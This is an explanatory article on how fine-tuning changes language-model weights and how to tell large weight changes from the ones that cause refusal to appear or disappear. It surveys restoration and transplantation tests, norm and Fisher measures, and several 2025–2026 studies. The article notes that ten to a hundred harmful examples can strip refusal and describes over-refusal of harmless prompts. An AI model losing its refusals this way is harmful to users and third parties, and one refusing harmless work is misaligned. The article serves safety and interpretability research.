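# Large weight changes and causally important weight changes in refusal fine-tuning

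## What are refusal fine-tuning, weight change and causal importance?

Refusal fine-tuning is further training that changes how often a language model declines harmful requests. Developers use it to make chat models refuse these requests, but other training can deliberately or accidentally remove the refusals. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers who want to explain the new behaviour often start by looking for the weights that changed most, but these are not necessarily the weights that control refusal.

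Suppose a chat model with 32 layers stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on new data. A team compares the old and new weights in each layer and finds that layer 30 changed about three times as much as any other. They conclude that the change in layer 30 caused the loss of refusal. They then restore the old weights in layer 30 and leave the other 31 layers as they are, but the model still complies with harmful requests. Undoing the change in layer 30 is therefore not enough to bring refusal back, and the cause may be a smaller change in another layer, such as layer 12.

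*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) maps the size of the weight changes made by a safety-training method named PreSafe. The largest changes, relative to the size of the original weights, were in the deeper layers, and the paper takes this as a sign that the training mainly reshapes the layers close to the output. That may well be right, but the size of the changes alone cannot establish it.

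### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can take up something from an earlier noun. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector h. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

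h ← h + Attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts h into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token of the answer comes from those scores.

The weights are the entries of the matrices inside these blocks. In Llama and Qwen, two widely studied open model families, every layer has seven main matrices: four in the attention block (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP block (gate, up and down). Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it has 224 of these matrices, which contain just under seven billion weights in total. The model uses the same weights for every prompt but computes new activations, such as the values of h, each time.

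Much research on refusal concerns activations. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* ties refusal to one direction in the residual stream. A direction is a fixed pattern that an activation can contain more or less of. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) lists later studies that describe several directions or a more distributed representation, so the number of directions is in dispute.

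### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of those responses, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises it. The weight change, or update, is what all these small shifts add up to:

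ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

One can compute weight change for a single entry, a matrix, a layer or the whole model. The result depends on which model counts as "before". *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides chat model training into pre-training on a large body of text, instruction fine-tuning, and safety fine-tuning. An update measured from the pre-trained model includes the changes from both fine-tuning stages, so isolating the safety stage requires measuring from the instruction-tuned model.

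Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the old weights alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, for each matrix the trainer has chosen to adapt. Their product, times a fixed scaling factor s, is the update:

ΔW = s · BA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado put adapters of this rank on the four attention matrices only, and add the products to the model's weights after each round of training. A map of weight changes in a model like theirs shows no changes in the MLP blocks because training could not change them, so the map partly reflects the experimenter's choice of where to put the adapters.

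*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that weight differences such as ΔW are not generally interpretable. This is one reason it is tempting to rely on the size of ΔW, which anyone with both sets of weights can compute.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning that affect refusal

**Safety training** teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Its examples pair these requests with responses that decline them, often alongside harmless requests with helpful answers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) study RealSafe-R1-7B, a model whose safety training used about 10,000 plain harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusal. Far fewer examples can make a difference when a model already refuses most harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*,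 Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models on 256 further safety examples, and the share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 6 or 7 per cent to zero.

Training on harmful data, in which harmful requests are paired with answers that comply, can remove refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that between ten and a hundred such examples can be enough.

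The last kind is harmless training that erodes refusal by accident. For example, a company fine-tunes a chat model for its own work on data that contain nothing harmful and nothing about refusing, and the model becomes less safe. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained versions of a Llama and a Qwen model on 100 ordinary instruction examples. Before this training, the models gave no unsafe answers to the harmful test prompts. Afterwards, they gave unsafe answers to between 59.6 and 85.7 per cent of them, depending on the model. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the range was 0.1 to 24.5 per cent. The models also lost some general ability, though far less than they lost in refusal. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two safety-trained Llama versions dropped by 14 and 16 points under full fine-tuning.

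What one looks for in ΔW depends on which of these produced the update. After safety training, one looks for changes that create refusal, and the training examples were largely about refusal. After harmless training, one looks for changes that destroy refusal, in an update that mostly serves some other task. Ranking changes by size would probably work less well there, since the largest changes may have to do with writing code or summarising German news. The weights that carry refusal after safety training also may not be the same ones that later training disturbs.

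### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model declines to answer. What counts as declining varies between papers. Lee and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it is fluent and opens with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I can't". Zong and colleagues inspected the answers by hand. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts whose answer a judge (usually another language model) labels harmful. The percentages from Guo and colleagues above are attack success rates.

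Subtracting the refusal rate from 100 does not give the percentage of unsafe responses. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts with both a refusal check and a safety classifier, and the two disagreed on 9,653 of them, more than a tenth. In 92 per cent of the disagreements, the response contained no recognisable refusal but the classifier rated it safe. Some of these responses only restated the request and said it was illegal.

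A rate counts whole answers, so it registers nothing until an answer flips. The refusal margin is finer. It is a score for refusing minus a score for complying, and the model refuses when it is positive. Guo and colleagues compute it from the logits z for the first token of the answer, using a set R of tokens that typically open a refusal and a set C of tokens that typically open a compliant reply:

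m(x) = max over t in R of z_t(x) − max over t in C of z_t(x)

Suppose a weight change lowers the margin on some prompt from 5 to 1. The model still refuses, so the refusal rate doesn't change. A second weight change then lowers the margin by another 1.5, to −0.5, and the model stops refusing. If we measured only the refusal rate, we would credit the second change with the whole effect, even though the first lowered the margin more. However, a margin based on the first token will count an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then complies.

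Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Test sets for it use prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Any claim to have found or repaired the source of refusal needs a check for over-refusal, because a model that declines every request also refuses every harmful one. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried brought refusal of harmful prompts back to 98 per cent, against 99 per cent in the original model, but the repaired model also refused 66 per cent of plainly harmless prompts, where the original refused none.

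### Causal importance

To say that a weight change caused a loss of refusal is to say something about a model that nobody trained: the same model without that change. The causal importance of a weight change is how much refusal differs when one removes or adds that change and holds the rest fixed. Write W₀ for the weights before fine-tuning, W for the weights after it, ΔW_c for the part of the update that lies in some component c (a layer, say), and R for the refusal rate or the average margin. There are then two quantities one might want:

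- the effect of removing the change: R(W − ΔW_c) − R(W)
- the effect of adding it: R(W₀ + ΔW_c) − R(W₀)

Restoration sets chosen weights back to their old values to measure the effect of removing a change, while transplantation copies chosen new weights into the old model to measure the effect of adding one. The two tests can give completely different results. For example, if fine-tuning damaged two layers and the damage in either one is enough to abolish refusal, restoring one layer has no effect because the other is still damaged. A researcher who only restored one layer at a time would therefore find no cause, even though transplanting either layer into the old model would abolish refusal.

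The answer therefore depends on the intervention. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, makes the same point about ablation, which removes or neutralises a component. According to the study, a small effect is evidence about that particular edit in its surrounding network, but does not establish that the component contributes nothing.

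Causal importance also depends on the prompts and on the pair of models. Zong and colleagues copied blocks of MLP weights from safety-trained models into matched models without the safety training. They tested each hybrid on sets of 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. With RealSafe-R1-7B as the donor, the MLP weights of layers 12 to 15 produced 6, 7 and 0 refusals on three benchmarks, and those of layers 8 to 11 produced 7, 10 and 3. In a second pair, built on Llama, layers 8 to 11 produced 2, 1 and 0. With 30 prompts per set, the small differences mean little, but the drop from 10 refusals to 1 on the second benchmark is large. A statement like "layers 8 to 11 control refusal" is incomplete without the pair of models, the prompts and the edit.

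With these definitions in hand, it is possible to separate three questions that papers on refusal often run together:

1. Where did the weights move?
2. Which of those movements produce the new behaviour?
3. Where could a developer protect the behaviour against later training?

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones shows where the weights moved, without running the model. Finding which changes produce the behaviour requires building altered models and testing each one on many prompts, so people use the size of a change as a shortcut. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* describes a search of this sort over 1,008 units of a model. Testing all of them properly took a lot of computation, so the search began by ranking the units by how much a LoRA adapter had changed them. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it can rule out a unit with a small, decisive change before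 anyone tests it.

Even a correct causal finding does not show how to protect refusal from harmful training. Lee and colleagues took models that had lost their refusal and replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model. In each model they found a depth at which this restored refusal. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the harmful training from the start. Freezing helped on several models when the data held only a few harmful examples. At a hundred examples, refusal was close to zero on all six models, because changes in the unfrozen layers were enough to remove it. Lee and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from research on factual knowledge, where the layer that causal tests identify as holding a fact is not the best layer to edit.

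## How are weight changes ranked by size?

Researchers rank weight changes by size by reducing each matrix's update, which may hold tens of millions of numbers, to a single number and then sorting the matrices or layers by it. Several measures can produce that number, and they can rank the same updates differently, so a claim that "layer 30 changed most" is incomplete unless it names the measure.

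### The common measures

Take a matrix with n entries, original weights W₀ and update ΔW, and write Δᵢⱼ for the change in the entry in row i and column j. The simplest measure is the absolute change of one entry, |Δᵢⱼ|. Averaging it over the matrix gives the mean absolute change:

mean absolute change = (1/n) Σ |Δᵢⱼ|

The average doesn't show how the change is distributed. A matrix in which one entry changed a lot can have the same average as a matrix in which every entry changed slightly. The largest entry, max |Δᵢⱼ|, measures only the weight that changed most.

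Most papers use the Frobenius norm:

‖ΔW‖_F = √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²)

Squaring makes large changes count for more, so an entry that moves by 0.01 contributes as much as a hundred entries that each move by 0.001. Squared norms also add up across matrices, unlike the norms themselves, so the squared norm, or update energy, is the natural way to express what share of the whole update lies in one layer. Lee and colleagues, for example, recorded the depth that contained three quarters of the update energy. This depth increased in all four models they profiled when they doubled the training examples from 50 to 100.

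The Frobenius norm takes no account of how big the matrix is. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate matrix of an MLP block has 14 times as many entries as the key matrix of an attention block. If every entry in both moves by the same amount, the gate matrix gets a norm about 3.7 times as large (the square root of 14), although none of its weights moved further. One can correct for this by computing the norm per parameter, which is the root-mean-square change of an entry:

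norm per parameter = ‖ΔW‖_F / √n

This measure ignores how many weights moved, so a tiny matrix can rank above a huge one. The total and the average can also move in opposite directions. When Lee and colleagues repeated their harmful training with more and more of the lower layers frozen, the total norm of the update fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted value, while the mean norm per matrix that could still change rose to 1.57 times its unrestricted value. Whether the update got smaller or larger depends on whether one considers the whole model or only the layers that were free to move.

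Another correction divides by the size of the original weights:

relative norm = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F

The relative norm divides the size of a matrix's change by the size of its original weights, because a shift of 0.01 is large for a weight of 0.02 but trivial for a weight of 2. However, it doesn't show the absolute amount of change, and it tends to rank matrices higher if their weights were small to begin with.

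Another measure is the number of entries that changed by more than a threshold. This count doesn't reflect how far each entry moved beyond the threshold, and a different threshold can give a different ranking. The count is nearly useless after LoRA training, because an adapter usually changes every entry of the matrix it modifies.

None of these measures records the direction of a change. They all assign the same size to scaling a layer's weights up by a tenth and scaling them down by a tenth. *SLDR* (2026) scaled individual layers up and down in four chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In some layers, scaling up produced more refusals and scaling down produced fewer. Other layers showed the reverse, and some hardly affected refusal either way.

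### One example, three winners

Suppose fine-tuning changes three matrices. Matrix A has a million entries, each of which changes by 0.001, and its original norm is 50. Matrix B has ten thousand entries, each of which changes by 0.005, and its original norm is 2. Matrix C has the same number of entries and the same original norm as A, but only one entry changes, by 0.2.

The Frobenius norm of A's update is √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1.0. For B it is √(10,000 × 0.005²) = 0.5, and for C it is simply 0.2. The other measures follow in the same way:

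| Measure | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Entries changed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | A |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1,000 | 50 | 0.2 | A |
| Relative norm | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.004 | B |
| Norm per parameter | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | B |
| Mean absolute change | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 | B |
| Largest entry | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.2 | C |

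Each of the three matrices ranks first on a valid measure. A received the most change in total, B changed most relative to its original size, and C contains the weight that moved furthest. Measures that rank the same matrix first can still give very different gaps. A's change is twice B's by Frobenius norm, four times B's by update energy, and twenty times B's by the sum of absolute changes. Any of the three matrices could be the one that matters for refusal, and the table gives no evidence about which.

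### Energy in the top singular directions

The measures so far treat a matrix as a bag of numbers, but a matrix also has structure. Singular value decomposition splits an update into a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input direction, v, and adds one output direction, u, to the result. The singular value σ is the strength of that response, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The squares of the singular values add up to the update energy, so one can ask what share of the energy the top k directions hold:

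top-k energy = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This share can differ greatly between updates that match on every row of the table above. Suppose matrix A is 1,000 by 1,000. If every entry goes up by 0.001, the whole update lies along one singular direction, so the top-1 energy is 100 per cent. If each entry instead goes up or down by 0.001 at random, the top-1 energy is about 0.4 per cent.

Top-k energy is a proportion, so it doesn't measure the total change. It also depends on how the model was trained. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 singular directions, whereas full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can produce 4,096. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama model on refusals with LoRA adapters of several ranks and found that the number of non-negligible singular values equalled the rank. A concentrated spectrum after LoRA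 training is therefore partly a result of the method, and is weaker evidence about refusal than it might seem.

Updates within that limit still vary a lot. Lee and colleagues compared rank-16 updates to Llama-3.1-8B that had all removed refusal. After their standard training, the top two directions held about 60 per cent of the energy. After a different form of training, they held 15 per cent, close to the minimum of 12.5 per cent for 16 directions. The second update was also smaller, with an average norm of 0.23 per matrix, compared with about 0.61 for the first.

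They summarised the same contrast with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the energy:

participation ratio = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

The ratio is 1 if one direction holds everything and 16 if 16 directions hold equal shares. The two updates had ratios of about 4.6 and 15.6.

### Why researchers rank by size

All the measures above need only two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved before and after fine-tuning). They don't require prompts or running the model, and they give the same result every time.

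Ranking weight changes by size takes much less computation than testing them causally. Restoring the 224 main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and testing each altered model on 100 prompts requires generating 22,400 answers. Restoring every pair requires about 2.5 million. Testing every combination is infeasible, so researchers need some way to choose which ones to test.

Someone who knows nothing about the training can also make a size map. Lee and colleagues assume a defender who has both the original and the damaged model but has never seen the harmful examples. People who download a modified model from a public site are usually in this position.

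### What researchers have inferred from size maps

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* provides the clearest recent example in refusal training. It studies PreSafe, which trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its written reasoning. During training, an added component called a linear head predicts from the model's last-layer activations whether a safe model would refuse the prompt, and training uses the head's errors to update the model's weights. For two models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, the paper plots the relative norm of the change in every weight matrix by layer and matrix type, on a logarithmic scale.

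The largest relative changes were in the gate and up matrices of the MLP blocks, and they were greater in the deeper layers. The MLP down matrices and the attention matrices changed comparatively little. From this the researchers drew several conclusions:

- PreSafe selectively alters specific MLP pathways and does not broadly disturb the model.
- The training signal from the linear head explains the pattern, because it pushes the model to encode more safety information before the reasoning begins.
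- The stability of the down matrices, which write the MLP's result back into the residual stream, fits with the model keeping its general ability.

The earlier conclusion that the training mainly reshapes the layers close to the output is justified if it means only that those layers changed most. Using it to explain why the model now refuses would require a test that restores those layers to their original weights, and the paper reports none. The paper does show that the linear head matters, because the attack success rate on one set of jailbreak prompts was 53.6 per cent without its signal and 18.8 per cent with it. But this comparison of two training methods doesn't show which weight changes produced the difference, and the smaller changes in the attention matrices could have contributed.

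Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, used layer-by-layer sizes to judge which layers are most critical for safety. Their case needs some care, because the map does not show what fine-tuning did. Panacea is a repair method for models that users have fine-tuned on partly harmful data. It adds one more change, ε, to the fine-tuned weights w:

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here h is the harmful loss, which is high when the model finds harmful answers improbable. Its gradient ∇h is the direction in which a small weight change raises that loss fastest, and ρ sets the overall size of ε. Wang and colleagues added up the absolute values of ε in each layer. The order differed between models:

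| Model | Where ε was largest |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Earlier layers |
| Gemma2-9B | Middle and final layers |
| Qwen2-7B | Rising through the model, with the peak in the final layers |

They took this as evidence that different layers matter for safety in different models, and suggested that defences should target specific layers in each.

This map is better evidence than a map of an ordinary update because ε follows the gradient, so its size in a layer reflects how sensitive the harmful loss is to small changes there. However, the gradient describes only very small steps, and in the published algorithm the final ε comes from a single batch of harmful examples, so the map could look different with another batch. Adding ε as a repair reduced the share of harmful answers from 44.3 to 20.1 per cent on the Llama model, from 39.6 to 10.7 on Gemma and from 14.1 to 5.2 on Qwen. These results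 confirm the effect of ε as a whole, but the order of the layers would need a separate test, such as adding ε to one layer at a time.

For Llama2-7B, Wang and colleagues also compare their map with six earlier studies that used other methods, such as disabling neurons or disturbing one group of layers at a time. Most of these studies found the important layers in the early or middle part of the model. One identified layers 8 to 11, another layers 0 to 12, and a third roughly layers 10 to 20. Wang and colleagues say it is still an open question how these statistics relate to one another.

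Researchers also make this kind of inference outside work on refusal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned to predict the paths of orbiting bodies. They fine-tuned all of its weights on a small set of examples to predict gravitational force. The relative norm of the weight change was below 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and above 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10. They took the larger changes in the deep blocks as a sign that fine-tuning was overwriting the model's internal representation of physics.

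The activations, as well as the size map, make it plausible that the weight changes overwrote physics information in the deep blocks. Activations in those blocks became very different from the original model's, while activations in the early blocks hardly changed. Speed and radius also became harder to read from the activations, although mass did not. However, the search for lost information covered only the 20 per cent of neurons whose weights had changed most, so it would have missed a loss in the other 80 per cent. These measurements also don't test whether restoring the deep blocks would recover the information.

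Mou and colleagues compared several methods of teaching refusal by the average Frobenius norm of the weight update. DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights much less than ordinary training on refusals, and they took this as the reason it preserves general ability better. But LoRA changed most layers more than full fine-tuning did, and it preserved general ability better still. On the Llama model, the score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 54.5 to 9.3 after full fine-tuning on refusals, but only to 53.5 after LoRA. Full DPO training on safety data alone also lowered it to 11.8, despite the smaller updates. These results concern general ability, not the causes of refusal, but they give reason not to treat the norm of an update as a measure of how much harm or good it does.

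### Size as a first screen

Size is a sound place to start because a weight that did not change during fine-tuning cannot be responsible for the change in refusal. If a component's update is zero, restoring its original weights does not alter the fine-tuned model, so refusal stays the same on every prompt. A researcher can rule out these weights without running any experiments.

A layer whose weights have not changed can still behave differently, because it may receive different inputs from the layers below. In the freezing experiments by Lee and colleagues, every layer up to the boundary kept the original model's weights, so its activations were also unchanged, and copying them over from the original model had no effect. If they had frozen a layer above some altered ones, its activations would have changed in response to the weight changes below it.

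Size also puts a ceiling on what an update can do directly. For any input x to the matrix:

‖ΔW x‖ ≤ σ₁‖x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F ‖x‖

Matrix C in the example above can therefore shift its output by at most 0.2 times the length of its input. This limit is a reason to give very small updates a low priority. However, an update with a large norm may shift the output by far less than its maximum on harmful prompts, and later layers can amplify a small shift into a different answer.

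A map of a model's weights is best used to decide what to test first. To study how harmless training erodes refusal, Guo and colleagues first mapped Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to each weight. The map ranked the MLP down matrices in the final layers highest. They then patched activations between models to test whether the late layers controlled refusal. Their map ranked weights by sensitivity, but a map of weight changes ranked by size can be used the same way.

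A study can only find out whether size is a good enough guide for this by also testing some of the weights that the map ranks low. It also helps to draw up the list using more than one measure. In the three-matrix example, testing only the top matrix by Frobenius norm would leave out B and C.

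## Why can a large change have little effect on refusal?

A large weight change has little effect on refusal if the refusal margin hardly depends on the weights that moved. The effect of changing a weight is roughly the size of the change multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to that weight. Ranking changes by size ignores this sensitivity, as well as whether each change pushes the model towards refusing or away from it.

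### The first-order effect

Write m for the refusal margin on a harmful prompt and Δᵢ for the change in weight i. The gradient gᵢ = ∂m/∂wᵢ is the slope of the margin with respect to that weight, or how much the margin rises per unit of increase in the weight. If the changes are small, their effects add up:

m(W₀ + ΔW) − m(W₀) ≈ Σ Δᵢgᵢ

Suppose the margin depends on only two weights, so that m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are activations from earlier in the model. On harmful prompts, x₁ = 0.01 and x₂ = 5. The margin starts at 0.3, so the model refuses. Fine-tuning then raises w₁ by 1.0 and lowers w₂ by 0.1.

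| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gradient (here, the input) | 0.01 | 5 |
| Effect on the margin | +0.01 | −0.5 |
| Margin after restoring only this weight | −0.20 | 0.31 |

The margin falls to −0.19 and the model complies. The change in w₁ is ten times larger than the change in w₂ and accounts for 99 per cent of the update energy, but it has a fiftieth of the effect on the margin. Restoring w₂ brings refusal back, while restoring w₁ lowers the margin slightly further because the change in w₁ had raised it.

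For a whole update, the same sum depends on the angle θ between the update and the gradient:

Σ Δᵢgᵢ = ‖ΔW‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

In the example, an update of the same norm pointing directly against the gradient would have lowered the margin by about 5. The actual update lowered it by 0.49 because it pointed mostly in a direction that barely affects the margin.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this sum to search for the weights behind a learned behaviour. They compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, multiply each weight change by its gradient, and add up the products within each attention head or MLP neuron. Instead of the refusal margin, they use an internal measure of whether the model is following a format rule, such as writing only in capitals. Computing the gradient scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took six seconds, while testing every neuron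 by copying its fine-tuned weights into the base model took about 25 hours.

### The second-order term and the limits of the approximation

The first-order sum treats each slope as fixed, but the slopes change as the weights move. The next term of the expansion accounts for this:

m(W₀ + ΔW) − m(W₀) ≈ Σ Δᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢ Hᵢⱼ Δⱼ

Hᵢⱼ measures how much the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. These values form the Hessian matrix. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight, and the other entries describe interactions between pairs of weights.

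Interactions between weight changes can affect the margin more than any term in the first-order sum. Suppose the margin contains a term a × b, where weight a writes a signal in layer 10 and weight b reads it in layer 20. Both weights start at 0 and rise to 1. The term's slope with respect to each weight equals the other weight, so both slopes start at 0. The first-order sum is therefore 0, but the interaction alone raises the margin by 1.

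The result also depends on where one measures the gradients. Gradients at the old weights estimate the effect of adding a change, while those at the new weights estimate the effect of removing it. In the a × b example, the gradients at the new weights correctly predict that restoring either weight lowers the margin by 1. Adding the two predictions gives a drop of 2, but restoring both weights lowers the margin by only 1.

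Even the second-order formula is reliable only for modest changes. The margin uses the highest-scoring refusal token and the highest-scoring compliance token, so its slope changes abruptly if an update makes "Sorry" overtake "I" as the most likely way to open a refusal.

Sun and colleagues checked how much these problems matter in practice by comparing their gradient scores with the exact tests. The gradient scores picked out about two thirds of the 20 attention heads that the exact tests ranked highest, at all three model sizes. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 53 per cent at 8 billion and 49 per cent at 13 billion. The scores are useful for listing candidates, but they missed about half of the top neurons in the largest model.

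Research on pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, used the same expansion much earlier. Deleting a weight of size u means changing it by −u. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper from 1989, assumed that training had reached a minimum of the error, where the slopes are zero. They also ignored interactions, which leaves a simple estimate:

cost of deleting a weight ≈ ½ h u²

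Here h is the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. Deleting a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.01 raises the error by 0.005, whereas deleting a smaller weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 raises it by 0.05, ten times as much.

They tested the estimate on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits from zip codes. Deleting weights in order of their estimated effect on error raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Deleting by size still did far better than deleting at random, which raised the error too much to fit on the same graph. The estimates matched the actual error for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30 per cent of the parameters. After that, the interactions and higher-order terms left out of the estimate became too large to ignore. A later paper, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argues that ranking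 by size often removes the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for low error.

These papers estimate how much deleting a weight increases general error, not how much undoing its fine-tuning change affects refusal. The same reasoning applies, though, because restoring a fine-tuned weight to its earlier value is also a change of known size whose effect depends on the slope and curvature.

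### Curvature and the Fisher matrix

Ordinary distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the two models behave. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, small changes in the weights can produce very large differences in the output for the same input. The Fisher information matrix provides a measure of distance that takes the model's behaviour into account. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Then

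F = average of ∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ

where the average runs over a set of prompts and over the model's own answers to them. A diagonal entry of F is the average squared slope of the log-probability for one weight. If the entry is large, a small change in that weight alters the answers' probabilities a lot. For a small update, ½ ΔᵀFΔ approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

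*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to estimate how much an update damages a model's safety. It defines the damage as the fall in the average log-probability of the desired answers. Its formula has no first-order term because it assumes that the original model was already optimal for those answers, so every slope was zero. The refusal margin is usually not at an optimum, since some small change would normally raise it further, so an estimate of how it changes must include the first-order term.

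The Fisher matrix also doesn't capture the sign of a change. In the two-weight example, suppose the probability of refusing is a standard logistic function of the margin. The Fisher entry for w₂ is then 250,000 times the entry for w₁, which correctly reflects that w₂ matters more. But the estimate ½ ΔᵀFΔ is proportional to the square of the change in the margin, so raising w₂ by 0.1 gives almost the same value as lowering it by 0.1, even though raising it makes refusal more likely and lowering it eliminates refusal.

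A large update can have little effect on refusal because sensitivity is often concentrated in a few directions, which the update can miss. Guo and colleagues computed a Fisher matrix for each block of weights in a model before its safety training, using harmful prompts paired with refusals. The top direction in each block accounted for 49 per cent of the sensitivity in the top 64, compared with 27 per cent for science questions.

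Springer and colleagues consider a random update to a model whose sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. If d of the model's n directions are sensitive, about d/n of the update's squared length falls in them. With 7 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one part in 70 million.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested updates of equal norm in different directions. In random directions, the models' scores on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge held steady over a considerable distance. In the worst direction they could find, the shortest step they tried ruined every score. Updates from fine-tuning fell between these extremes. After brief training on harmful data, the safety score collapsed quickly along the direction of the update, but the other scores held up about as well as in random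 directions.

They also estimated how common the harmless directions are. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Noise of that size has a Frobenius norm of about 41 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the updates that removed refusal from a Llama model had an average norm of at most about 0.61 per matrix. The harmless change is nearly seventy times as large as the harmful one, though this comparison is rough because the models differ.

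Real fine-tuning does not move in random directions, and harmless training often erodes refusal. Springer and colleagues propose that training starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, and the curvature of the training loss then bends its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time early in training. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with the fourth power of time, which means that doubling the training time would multiply the damage by at least 16. The initial gradient is therefore a poor guide to where a long training run will end up.

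Their experiments test a simpler prediction, that the damage depends on how much the final update overlaps with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on seven datasets and computed an approximate version of ΔᵀFΔ for each update. With full fine-tuning, most of the datasets that made the models more harmful also produced a higher overlap, although one set of instruction examples was an exception. With LoRA there was no clear relationship. They suggest that LoRA changes the model's main directions enough to make a Fisher matrix from the original model unreliable.

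A weight change can also have little effect when the margin is highly sensitive to that weight, because the effect depends on how far the weight moves. Suppose the example had a third weight, with an input of 100 on harmful prompts. The margin is 20 times as sensitive to it as to w₂, but if fine-tuning moves it by only 0.0001, it contributes just 0.01. A Fisher map shows which weights could change the answer if they moved, whether or not fine-tuning moved them. Some of those weights may affect every kind of answer. For example, damaging a weight that the model needs for grammatical English would also make a well-formed refusal less likely. This is one reason Guo and colleagues computed a second map for science questions and then patched activations instead of drawing a causal conclusion from curvature.

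### Updates that harmful prompts do not activate

The gradient for a weight inside a matrix has two parts. Let x be the input to the matrix, and let δᵢ be the amount by which the margin rises per unit of increase in output i. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then δᵢxⱼ. Splitting the update into its singular directions gives its first-order effect at one token position:

δᵀ ΔW x = Σ σₖ (δ · uₖ)(vₖ · x)

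The singular value σₖ is the size of the k-th component of the change. The product vₖ · x measures how strongly the prompt activates that component, and δ · uₖ measures how much the margin depends on its output. The Frobenius norm depends only on the σ values. If the activations on harmful prompts are orthogonal to every input pattern vₖ, then ΔW x is zero and the update has no effect on those prompts, however large it is.

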